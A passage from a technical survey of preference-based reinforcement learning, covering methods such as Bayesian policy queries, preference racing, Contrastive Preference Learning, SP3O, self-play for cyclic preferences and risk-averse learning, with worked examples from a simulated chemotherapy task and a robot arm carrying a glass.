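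*Expected belief change* generates many candidate queries and works out how much each one would shift the posterior on average over the two possible answers. From the starting probabilities in the example, the slow-fast query shifts a total of 0.64 in expectation and the slow-medium query 0.61, so the algorithm would ask about slow and fast. This takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement. (A later section covers the general problem of choosing informative queries.)

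They tested the method on four simulated control problems: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. The policies had 12 parameters for the robot and the pole, 16 for the car and 100 for the bicycle. The method learned the target policy in all four, whichever way it chose its queries.

The choice of queries mattered a lot in some problems and hardly at all in others. For the car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Many different parameter settings drive the car in almost the same way, so random pairs of clips often looked alike and the answers carried little information. The results for the pole were similar. For the two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough. The bicycle clips were longer, at 300 steps (a few seconds of riding), and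 began close to balance. Poor policies were then easy to spot and good ones were not especially rare, so random queries did about as well as chosen ones.

A program with a hand-designed target policy answered the queries in place of a human expert, using the same distance measure and noise that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm can recover a policy when its model of the expert is right, but not whether people judge clips by their distance from an ideal run. People may not, since someone watching the arm would probably care about a spill much more than its distance in joint angles suggests.

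### Racing policies against each other

*Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2013), by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, does not use a distance. It builds on evolutionary search, which creates a small population of policies by varying their parameters at random, keeps the best few and varies those again. This kind of search depends only on which policies are best, not on how much better they are, so comparisons can replace rewards with little other change. In the experiments, each generation had six policies, and the search kept three.

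A "race" picks the survivors. The algorithm runs every policy several times, compares each run of one policy with each run of another, and records the share of wins. With $n$ runs per policy, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true share lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed share with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 40 runs and $\delta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.19. A policy that wins 70% of the comparisons is then almost certainly better than its opponent, while one that wins 60% needs more runs. The algorithm ranks policies by how many opponents they beat, which gives a usable ranking even when the policies form a cycle. As soon as a policy is almost certain to be in or out of the top three, the algorithm stops running it.

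This requires many comparisons. When one policy wins 60% of the comparisons, identifying it as the better one at the same confidence takes 150 runs of each policy, or 22,500 comparisons for a single pair. A real race needs wider margins because it tests many pairs at once. Wirth and colleagues point out that none of these answers can be reused for the next generation, whereas in the Bayesian method every answer continues to affect the posterior.

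Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested preference-based racing on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose. A fixed rule that put the patient's survival first made the comparisons, so it was practical to use the large number the method needed. After 5,000 training runs, 20.9% of simulated patients died within six months under the policies from preference-based racing, compared with 28.3% under the same evolutionary search with a numeric reward and 33.7% under SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over twelve months the differences mostly disappeared, with death rates of 71.1%, 72.4% and 75.5%. The six-month result is decent evidence that the preference rule was a better objective than the hand-written reward for keeping patients alive. It provides little evidence about learning from a person, who could not answer that many questions.

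### Why the early methods faded

The distance function was the biggest weakness of the Bayesian method. If the laboratory in the example measured positions in centimetres, every distance would be a hundred times larger. The first answer would then rule out the fast policy, and a single mistaken answer could permanently eliminate the right one. Rescaling $\sigma$ could fix this, but there is no such easy fix for combining different quantities. The plain distance treats a tilt of 0.1 radians as equal to a detour of 0.1 metres, and anyone who wants a different weighting has to set it by hand, which is the trade-off problem that comparisons were supposed to solve. Wirth and colleagues add that such distances work poorly when the state has many dimensions and may be hard to define when it isn't continuous.

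Both methods also searched over a small number of policy parameters. That worked for controlling a pole on a cart, but a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images may have millions of parameters. Neither Monte Carlo sampling with fresh simulations at every step nor random variation works well with that many. Most later work adopted neural reward models, which did not limit the size of the policy in this way.

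### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), found a way to fit a large neural policy directly to comparisons, with no distance function and no simulator. The derivation starts from the *advantage* of an action,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the long-run return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the long-run return from behaving optimally throughout. The advantage measures how much an action gives away. Hejna and colleagues assume that experts prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose advantages add up to more. (Whether people really judge clips like this is the subject of a later section.) The probability of preferring $\sigma^+$ to $\sigma^-$ is then a logistic function of the difference between the two sums.

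The next step is to change the objective slightly, so that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly, with weight $\alpha$. In each state the best policy now maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[ Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) \big].$$

The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. The constant that makes these probabilities sum to one turns out to be $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$, which gives

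$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The advantage is therefore just the logarithm of the best policy's own probabilities, times a constant. Substituting this into the expert's choice probability removes the advantage altogether and leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\Big(-\alpha \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^+_{i,t} \mid s^+_{i,t}) - \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^-_{i,t} \mid s^-_{i,t}) \Big]\Big)}.$$

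This is the earlier Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of utilities. For example, take two-step segments with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting. If the policy gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rejected actions 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.05, and the predicted probability of the expert's choice is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

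Like Wilson and colleagues' likelihood, CPL measures how well a policy agrees with the preferred clip. But instead of simulating the policy and measuring distances, it uses the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. It also doesn't require the two clips to begin in the same state. Direct Preference Optimization, a method best known for its use in language models, is the special case of CPL in which each clip is a single step and both start from the same state.

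Credit assignment remains a problem because, apart from discounting, one comparison pushes down the probability of every action in the rejected segment equally hard. If careful carrying ends in a spill, the careful steps also become less likely, and only other comparisons can restore their probability.

### Actions that nobody compared

CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited answers from an expert who fits the assumption, but with finite data several policies can fit the answers equally well. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. Suppose the actions are carrying the glass slowly, carrying it quickly, and swinging it over the laptop, and the expert has compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these answers perfectly, because the loss depends only on the ratio between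 the first two probabilities.

To fix this, they multiply the rejected segment's log-probabilities by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss per answer is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training now favours the first, which keeps to actions in the data.

### Results against a reward model

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They recorded runs from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut them into segments of 64 steps, and used a well-trained policy to compute which segment had less regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward model from the same comparisons and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

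CPL did better than the other methods on five of the six tasks, both with 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments and with every possible pair among 2,500 segments. When the policies used camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with the complete set of pairs, but the two methods performed about equally when trained on the 10,000 comparisons. CPL trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million in 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

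These results favour CPL partly because the answers came from the regret model it assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should help P-IQL as well, since a reward model fitted to such answers approximates the advantage, which is an unusually easy reward to optimise. That seems right, but it leaves open how well CPL does when experts judge differently. The results also rely on the complete set of pairs, which is more than people would normally supply. Even an expert who made no mistakes would need to give about 25,000 answers to sort 2,500 segments.

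They also used real human answers, 100 or 500 per dataset, on simulated walking and hopping. In the scores below, 100 roughly matches a well-trained policy. Preference Transformer, another reward-model method, uses a transformer network to score behaviour.

| Task and data | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
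| Hopper, medium and expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, early training runs | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, early training runs | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest it did badly on the second because a single user labelled that dataset by rules planned in advance, and such labels may not follow the regret model. If so, CPL is quite sensitive to how the expert judges.

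### Learning from segments while practising

CPL learns from a fixed dataset. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, published in August, apply the direct approach to an agent that keeps practising and asking. Each round begins with runs of the current policy, called the reference policy. The algorithm cuts these runs into segments of $L$ steps, pairs the segments at random and collects several answers for each pair. If 35 of 50 answers favour the first segment, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap in return, $D$, at about 0.85. No reward model stores this gap. It goes straight into the policy's loss:

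$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_{n,k} \mid s^1_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_{n,k} \mid s^1_{n,k})} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_{n,k} \mid s^2_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_{n,k} \mid s^2_{n,k})}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the two segments, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the update. Only the first fraction changes during the update. When $D$ is positive, lowering the loss makes the first segment's actions more likely, and a larger gap has a stronger effect. The algorithm also uses each pair with the segments swapped and the sign of $D$ reversed. The fractions correct for the segments having come from the reference policy rather than the updated one, so one batch of answers can be used for several updates. The full version also limits how much the loss can fall when any action's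 probability moves more than 20% away from its value under the reference policy.

A short segment leaves out most of what happens afterwards. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator judges the reward within the segment plus a rough estimate of how the current policy will go on from there. Under this assumption they prove that segments give the same direction of improvement as whole runs. They also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from $N_s$ observed steps:

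$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N_s}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the largest error in the evaluator's guess about the future. Longer segments increase the first term, because fewer of them fit into the same viewing time, and shrink the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guess about the future has a weight of 0.96 for segments of 5 steps and 0.61 for segments of 50. In a simulated running task, the best segment length grew with the viewing budget, as the bound predicts.

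Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, on three simulated bodies. In the longest runs, SP3O did best on each body with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried, though picking the best length afterwards somewhat overstates its performance. They did not test a reward-model method on any control task, so it is still unknown whether SP3O would beat one given the same answers.

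I expect the main difficulty would be getting the answers from a person. The simulated teacher gave 50 answers per pair and knew how each run continued. Runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20 give 2,250 pairs per round, or about 11 million answers over 100 rounds. At five seconds per answer, a person would need almost two years without a break.

### With or without a reward model

Leaving out the reward model makes the system simpler. P-IQL has to learn a reward, two kinds of value function and a policy, and an error in any of the first three can make the policy worse. CPL learns only the policy, which also avoids an ambiguity in fitted rewards. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it may change what the agent does when runs vary in length. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, which rules out such shifts. CPL also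 has no learned reward for the policy to hack, although the example of the swing over the laptop shows that a direct method can go wrong outside its data too.

Without a reward model, direct methods mainly lose the use of unlabelled experience. A reward model trained on 500 answers can score a million steps that nobody has judged, and reinforcement learning can then use them all. CPL's loss function includes only segments that appear in a comparison, so for their test with human answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the expert's choices between whole segments and used it to label the rest of the data. This let CPL use the unlabelled experience but made it depend on a learned model of the expert's preferences again. Assmus and colleagues suggest something similar to reduce the number of answers SP3O needs, and acknowledge that it may bring back the problems of a reward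 model.

A CPL policy gives every step a score, $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, but this score is an advantage, which depends on the dynamics as well as on what the expert wants. The policy therefore can't be reused as a scorer for a heavier arm, as a reward for keeping the glass upright could be. The best motor commands change with the arm, and the advantages change too, so the old policy's scores would be higher for movements that suited the old arm.

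## Ranking actions in a simulated cancer treatment

A preference model ranks the actions available in each state without scoring them individually. The main example is preference-based approximate policy iteration, which Fürnkranz and colleagues tested on a simulated course of chemotherapy. They wanted to choose monthly drug doses without assigning a numerical value to a patient's death.

### From trial runs to votes

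The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, try every action several times, each time following the current policy to the end of the run. These trial runs are called *rollouts*.
3. Compare the rollouts for each pair of actions. If one action wins significantly more often, record that it is better in this state.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier on these records to predict the better action from the state.
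5. Let the classifiers vote in each state. The new policy takes the winning action.

The loop ends when the policy barely changes or after a set number of rounds. Wirth and colleagues point out that this approach makes actions easier for an expert to compare, because the expert can look at sample outcomes under a known policy instead of imagining how an ideal policy would continue.

Suppose the actions are a low, a medium and a high dose. For one patient, the classifiers give the medium dose 0.7 of a vote against the low dose, low 0.6 against high, and medium 0.8 against high. The other dose in each pair gets the rest of the vote. Low has 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 votes, medium has 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and high has 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the policy chooses the medium dose.

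An older algorithm, by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), trains a single classifier to predict the best action. It can learn from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others, which becomes rare when there are many similar actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared this method with the pairwise one on balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, using ordinary numeric rewards. With nine actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states for the pole and 15% for the car, while the pairwise method could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions grew, the older method succeeded less often, but the pairwise method's success rate hardly changed.

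### The simulated patients

The patients in the treatment study were simulated, and a fixed rule made all the comparisons. The simulation comes from the 2009 study whose designers had scored a death at −60. It describes a patient by two numbers, tumour size $Y$ and toxicity $X$ (how badly the drug has affected the patient). Each month the policy picks a dose $D$ between 0 and 1, and the two numbers change by

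$$\Delta Y = 0.15\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5), \qquad \Delta X = 0.1\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5),$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting values. Once the tumour is gone, it never returns. The death rate at any moment is $\exp(-4 + X + Y)$, so a patient who stayed at a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5 would have a 13% chance of dying within a month.

The dose cancels out of the sum $X + Y$. As long as some tumour remains, a higher dose shrinks it by as much as it adds to toxicity, so the immediate risk of death stays the same. Helping a patient therefore means eliminating the tumour and then cutting the dose. For example, if tumour and toxicity both start at 0.5, one month at the highest dose removes the tumour and raises toxicity to 1.15. Two months at the lowest dose then bring toxicity down to 0.29. If the patient stays on the highest dose instead, toxicity reaches 4.4 after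 six months.

To compare two six-month treatments, Fürnkranz and colleagues used this rule:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that treatment is better.
- If the patient dies under both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them. Otherwise they are incomparable, unless they tie on both.

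The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated patients, with four possible doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). For each pair of doses in a state, ten pairs of rollouts were compared, and a preference was recorded if a statistical test showed that one dose won significantly more often.

They then tested it on 200 new patients against five baselines: each of the four doses given every month, and a dose picked at random every month. No policy beat another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. Assigning each patient at random to one of the constant doses, in suitable proportions, could beat monthly random dosing on both measures, but no such assignment could beat the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had a lower death rate than every baseline, and the differences were statistically significant.

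The baselines were weak, however. None of them took the patient's condition into account, so none could stop high doses once the tumour had gone. The comparison also included no policy trained on a numeric reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues later tested one on simulated cancer patients, and the preference rule did better at six months.

The method also doesn't entirely avoid weighing deaths against other outcomes. Survival beats death in any single comparison, whatever the side effects, but the statistical test counts every win equally. If one dose gives the better result in nine pairs of rollouts but the patient given it dies in the tenth, that dose wins nine to one, so a death counts for no more than a slightly larger tumour. This probably does little harm here, because the simulated death rate rises with tumour size and toxicity. Equal counting could matter in a task where the action that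 usually works best occasionally causes a disaster.

### A simulator, few actions and many rollouts

Trying every dose on the same patient requires a simulator that can return to any state, because a real patient can't go back to the start of the month.

The number of classifiers grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. Four doses need 6 classifiers and 17 actions need 136. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings each has 2,187 possible actions, which would need about 2.4 million classifiers.

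The method also needs many comparisons. Four doses form six pairs, and each pair is compared ten times, so each state takes 60 comparisons. If each of the 1,000 training patients supplied just one state, a round would take 60,000 comparisons, or 83 hours of an expert's time at five seconds each, and training could last ten rounds. Comparing only two actions in each state also works, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found that it uses rollouts less efficiently, because one rollout for each of five actions can give ten comparisons, while one for each of two actions gives only one.

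Fürnkranz and colleagues' method needs many comparisons partly because it has no equivalent of the Bellman equation for preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it, so what the algorithm learns about one state improves its estimates for others. Two follow-up methods by Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) reduced the number of comparisons by treating a preferred run as evidence about the actions taken during it. Wirth and colleagues caution that this evidence relies on heuristics that can be wrong.

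### Preferences that no utility function fits

A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, but the treatment rule leaves some of them incomparable. To compare policies despite this, Fürnkranz and colleagues use a form of *stochastic dominance*, in which one policy is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that outcome or something better.

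A treatment might end in full recovery, a cure with severe side effects, a remaining tumour with mild side effects, or death. The two middle outcomes are incomparable.

| Chance of | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 50% | 10% |
| Cure with severe side effects, or better | 70% | 50% |
| Remaining tumour with mild side effects, or better | 70% | 20% |

Policy 1 is better on every line, no matter how we weigh severe side effects against a remaining tumour. If policy 2 instead led to full recovery 60% of the time and death 40%, neither policy would dominate, and the choice would depend on how much worse death is than the middle outcomes.

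*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* keeps "incomparable" as a possible answer and fits a reward with several components. This makes the fitting harder because, as the paper proves, with several objectives no model that meets its requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility differences. A convex loss has no false minima where the fitting could get stuck. Without one, the paper's bound on the error also contains a term that doesn't vanish.

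Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A utility function would need $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$, which is impossible. The cycle in the 2013 survey arose because each policy produced a range of runs. Cycles can also arise between single options when several experts vote, even if each of them is consistent. Suppose three doctors rank the doses as follows:

- Doctor 1: low, medium, high.
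- Doctor 2: medium, high, low.
- Doctor 3: high, low, medium.

Low beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats high by two to one, and high beats low by two to one. Fürnkranz and colleagues' classifiers could record this cycle, since each pair has its own classifier. But with symmetrical predictions each dose gets the same total vote, so the vote count can't choose between them. (A later section covers other problems of pooling experts.)

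Suppose that 40% of a large group of doctors agree with doctor 1, 20% with doctor 2 and 40% with doctor 3. Low beats medium with 80% of the votes, medium beats high with 60%, and high beats low with 60%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair assigns low the highest utility, because low wins 60% of its votes overall. A policy that maximises this utility always gives the low dose, although 60% of the doctors prefer the high dose to the low one.

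### A policy that no other beats on average

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a *minimax winner*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can choose actions at random. In the example, it gives the low dose 20% of the time, the medium dose 20% and the high dose 60%. Against "always low", it gets 50% of the votes when it also picks low (a tie), 20% when it picks medium and 60% when it picks high, for an average of 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 50%. It also averages 50% against "always medium" and "always high".

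Random choice suits some tasks better than others. A robot can reasonably vary its route between runs, but a patient may object to a randomly chosen dose.

Finding the minimax winner amounts to solving a game between two policies, each trying to produce behaviour that the experts prefer to the other's. Training two policies against each other is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough because the game is symmetrical: a gain for one player is an equal loss for the other, and both choose from the same options. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), keeps a queue $Q$ of the policy's 10 to 100 most recent runs and gives each new run the reward

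$$r(\tau) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\tau' \in Q} P(\tau, \tau'),$$

where $P(\tau, \tau')$ is 1 if the new run wins the comparison, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. It spreads this reward evenly over the steps of the run, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest. As the policy changes, so does the reward. If the policy gives mostly low doses, high doses win more comparisons and become more common, which then gives medium doses an advantage. The policy may keep moving around the cycle, but in the theoretical version of SPO its average over all rounds approaches the minimax winner.

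Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they kept updating during training. All the preferences were synthetic.

| Source of preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Votes of three groups on three options, forming a cycle | SPO came very close to the minimax winner; the reward model usually led to a single option |
| A cycle over where a simulated four-legged robot ends its run | SPO moved the robot's final position around a full circle over the course of training |
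| A hidden reward, with no errors | SPO matched or beat the reward model on simulated control tasks |
| A hidden reward, with some answers flipped at random | SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others |
| A hidden reward, with a limit on how much the robot may earn in the last quarter of a run | SPO learned to earn more before the limit applied; the reward model often failed to |

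The last row's test depends on the timing of rewards within a run, which is hard to capture with a reward model that scores single steps. When answers are flipped, a reward model can average out the errors over many comparisons, but SPO has no reward model to do this.

These experiments show that SPO works when comparisons are very easy to obtain. With a queue of 50, a training run of 10,000 trajectories needs half a million comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a model on a fixed set of human comparisons to predict which of two trajectories is preferred, then using its predictions in place of further human comparisons. Unlike a utility function, such a model can represent cyclic preferences, but they did not test this version.

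Self-play has since spread to generative models. *RSPO* (2025) applies it to language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to ordinary control. It learns a reward for each of several objectives, but it assumes that preferences never form cycles and leaves cyclic preferences to future work.

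### Learning to avoid the worst outcomes

In 2017, Wirth and colleagues suggested giving more weight to comparisons that involve dangerous runs. Later work has mostly changed the objective instead. A common choice is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 6, while a bold one earns 8 in nine runs out of ten and −5 in the tenth. The bold policy has the higher average return, 6.7, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ its CVaR is only (−5 + 8)/2 = 1.5, compared with 6 for the cautious policy. CVaR penalises bad outcomes but doesn't set the limit on the worst run that Wirth and colleagues had asked for.

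Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, proved regret bounds for learning from trajectory comparisons with two kinds of risk objective. A *static* objective depends on the returns of whole runs, as in the example. A *nested* one applies the same caution at every step and is more conservative. For both, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The theory assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features of the run. Their algorithm had lower regret than two earlier ones on a small problem with four states and three actions. They also ran it on a simulated running robot, using 10,000 comparisons generated from the true reward.

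Risk-averse learning is especially sensitive to wrong answers, because a few bad runs determine the result. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary who can flip up to $C$ answers. When the dynamics are known, their bound on regret over $K$ runs is roughly

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

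where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that links utility differences to choice probabilities. Going from $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary average, to $\alpha = 0.04$ makes the first term 5 times as large and the term for flipped answers 25 times as large. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its reward estimate is still uncertain, since a false answer does most damage there. On a two-step synthetic problem with 20 flipped answers and known dynamics, this roughly halved the regret, from about 5,400 to 2,650. A version that ignored the possibility of flipped answers sometimes had even lower regret, but with enough flips its confidence ranges no longer contained the true reward.

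The $\kappa$ in the bound brings back the problem of assigning a numerical value to death. For two equally good runs, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is 0.25. If experts prefer survival to death 99.9% of the time, the slope for that comparison is about 0.001, and the bound becomes 250 times as large. The more certain experts are that an outcome is terrible, the less we can learn from their answers about how terrible it is, and CVaR depends heavily on that value.

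## Estimating an expert's utility from a few dozen comparisons

Learning a utility function takes far fewer comparisons than ranking the doses did in the cancer simulation. Most of the methods that solved small control problems with 5 to 40 comparisons learn one. The early ones assume that utility is a weighted sum of features of the run, so they only have to learn the weights. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag developed this approach between 2011 and 2014.

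### Describing a run by how it spends its time

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) is motivated by swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward a single robot should get, and an expert can't demonstrate the task by steering one robot. But the expert can watch two attempts and say which was better.

Akrour and colleagues based the utility on the robot's log of sensor and motor readings rather than on the policy's parameters, because a tiny change to a neural network's parameters can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Their algorithm groups similar readings into clusters and starts a new cluster when a reading is too far from all the existing ones. Feature $k$ of a run, $\psi_k(\tau)$, is the share of time the robot spends in cluster $k$, and the utility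 is the weighted sum $U(\tau) = w^\top \psi(\tau)$.

For example, suppose the arm carrying the glass spends 70% of a run upright and slow, 20% upright and fast, and 10% tilted. With weights of 1, 2 and −10, the utility is 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1. A run that is upright and slow throughout has a utility of 1.

To find the weights, the algorithm minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - w^\top[\psi(\tau_i^+) - \psi(\tau_i^-)]\big).$$

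An answer adds no penalty if the preferred run leads by at least 1, and the penalty rises steadily as the lead falls below 1 or turns negative. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much the penalties count relative to this term. This standard method is called a ranking support vector machine.

The robot then needs a new policy to show the expert. The 2011 method found one with an evolutionary search that scored each policy by its utility plus a bonus for visiting different clusters from earlier runs. Without the bonus, visiting a new cluster would not raise a policy's score, because clusters that no earlier run has visited have a weight of zero.

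### Expected utility of selection

A novelty bonus rewards any difference, including differences that can only make the run worse. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a rule that Viappiani and Boutilier had developed for recommender systems. Instead of a single best set of weights, the rule considers all the weights that agree with the answers so far. If $\tau^*$ is the best run the expert has seen, the *expected utility of selection* of a new run $\tau$ is

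$$\text{EUS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max\big(U_w(\tau),\, U_w(\tau^*)\big)\big].$$

The maximum is there because the expert keeps the better of the old and new runs, so the old one is still available if the new one is worse.

Suppose only two utilities are left for the arm, and they are equally likely. The expert cares about either speed (10 times the share of time spent moving fast) or safety (10 times the share of time spent far from the laptop).

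| Run | Time fast | Time far from laptop | Utility if speed matters | Utility if safety matters | Average utility | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Slightly better on both | 60% | 60% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast dash past the laptop | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Slow hover over the laptop | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly slower and safer | 40% | 60% | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

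Maximising the average utility would select the second run. A large enough novelty bonus would select the hover, which differs most from the current best but can't improve on it. The expected utility of selection is highest for the dash, at (9 + 5)/2 = 7. If the expert prefers the dash, the arm gains 4 points of utility. If not, it has only used up one question.

The last run would distinguish the two utilities just as well as the dash, but it scores lower because there is less to gain from it. Criteria such as information gain, which a later section covers, ignore this difference because they measure only how much an answer would reveal about the expert's utility. If the chance that speed matters falls below 25%, the dash scores less than 6 and the rule selects the small, certain improvement.

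With hundreds of features, averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation. For each new run it considers, APRIL instead fits the ranking machine twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. It then adds the new run's utility under the first fit to the old run's utility under the second, giving more weight to whichever preference fits the expert's earlier answers more easily. In a test on 1,000 random points, this came close to a direct estimate of the average. The approximation got worse as the number of features rose from 10 to 100, and picking points at random became more competitive.

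### An expert who makes mistakes

Keeping only the weights that agree with every answer is risky, because one wrong answer can rule out the right weights. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) addressed wrong answers, whether from error or lack of interest. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues made them central to the method in *Programming by Feedback* (2014), and expected them to be most common at the start of training, when every run is bad, and at the end, when every run is good.

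Let $z$ be the true utility of the first run minus that of the second. In their model, the expert always answers correctly if the gap is larger than some threshold $\delta$. For smaller gaps, the probability of preferring the first run rises in a straight line from 0 at $z = -\delta$ to 1 at $z = \delta$. The threshold can change from one answer to the next, because people change their minds and several people may take turns. If every threshold between 0 and $M$ is equally likely, the average probability is

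$$P(\text{prefers first}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac{M}{|z|}\right) \quad \text{for } |z| \le M.$$

With $M = 10$, an expert who cares about speed chooses the dash over the current best 88% of the time, and one who cares about safety chooses it 12% of the time. If the expert chooses the dash, the probability that they care about speed rises from 50% to 88%, rather than to 100%.

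Mistakes also reduce the value of asking, because the expert may keep the wrong run. The dash's expected utility of selection falls from 7 to about 6.5. Akrour and colleagues prove that the drop is never more than about $M/20$, which is 0.5 here. They therefore ignore mistakes when choosing the next run and allow for them only when updating the weights.

Experiments in a simulated grid world varied both the expert's actual error level and the level the algorithm assumed. When the algorithm assumed a less reliable expert than the real one, the expert made more errors, because the algorithm learned more slowly from each answer and kept showing poor runs, which were harder to tell apart. But the simulated expert's errors depended only on the utility gap, so this result may not hold for a person who errs out of boredom.

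### What one contradictory answer does

The loss functions used by the methods in the 2017 survey differ most when an answer contradicts the rest. In the table, $d$ is the fitted utility of the run the expert preferred minus that of the other run. The middle columns give the loss at $d = -2$ and $d = -10$. The last two columns give the utility gap that best fits ten answers about the same pair of runs, ignoring any penalty on large weights.

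| Loss | Formula | Behind by 2 | Behind by 10 | Best gap, 9 answers to 1 | Best gap, 6 answers to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-d)$ | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 2.1 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Normal cumulative | $-\log \Phi(d)$ | 3.8 | 53 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Piecewise linear | $-d$ if $d > 0$, otherwise $-2d$ | 4 | 20 | as large as the limits allow | 0 |
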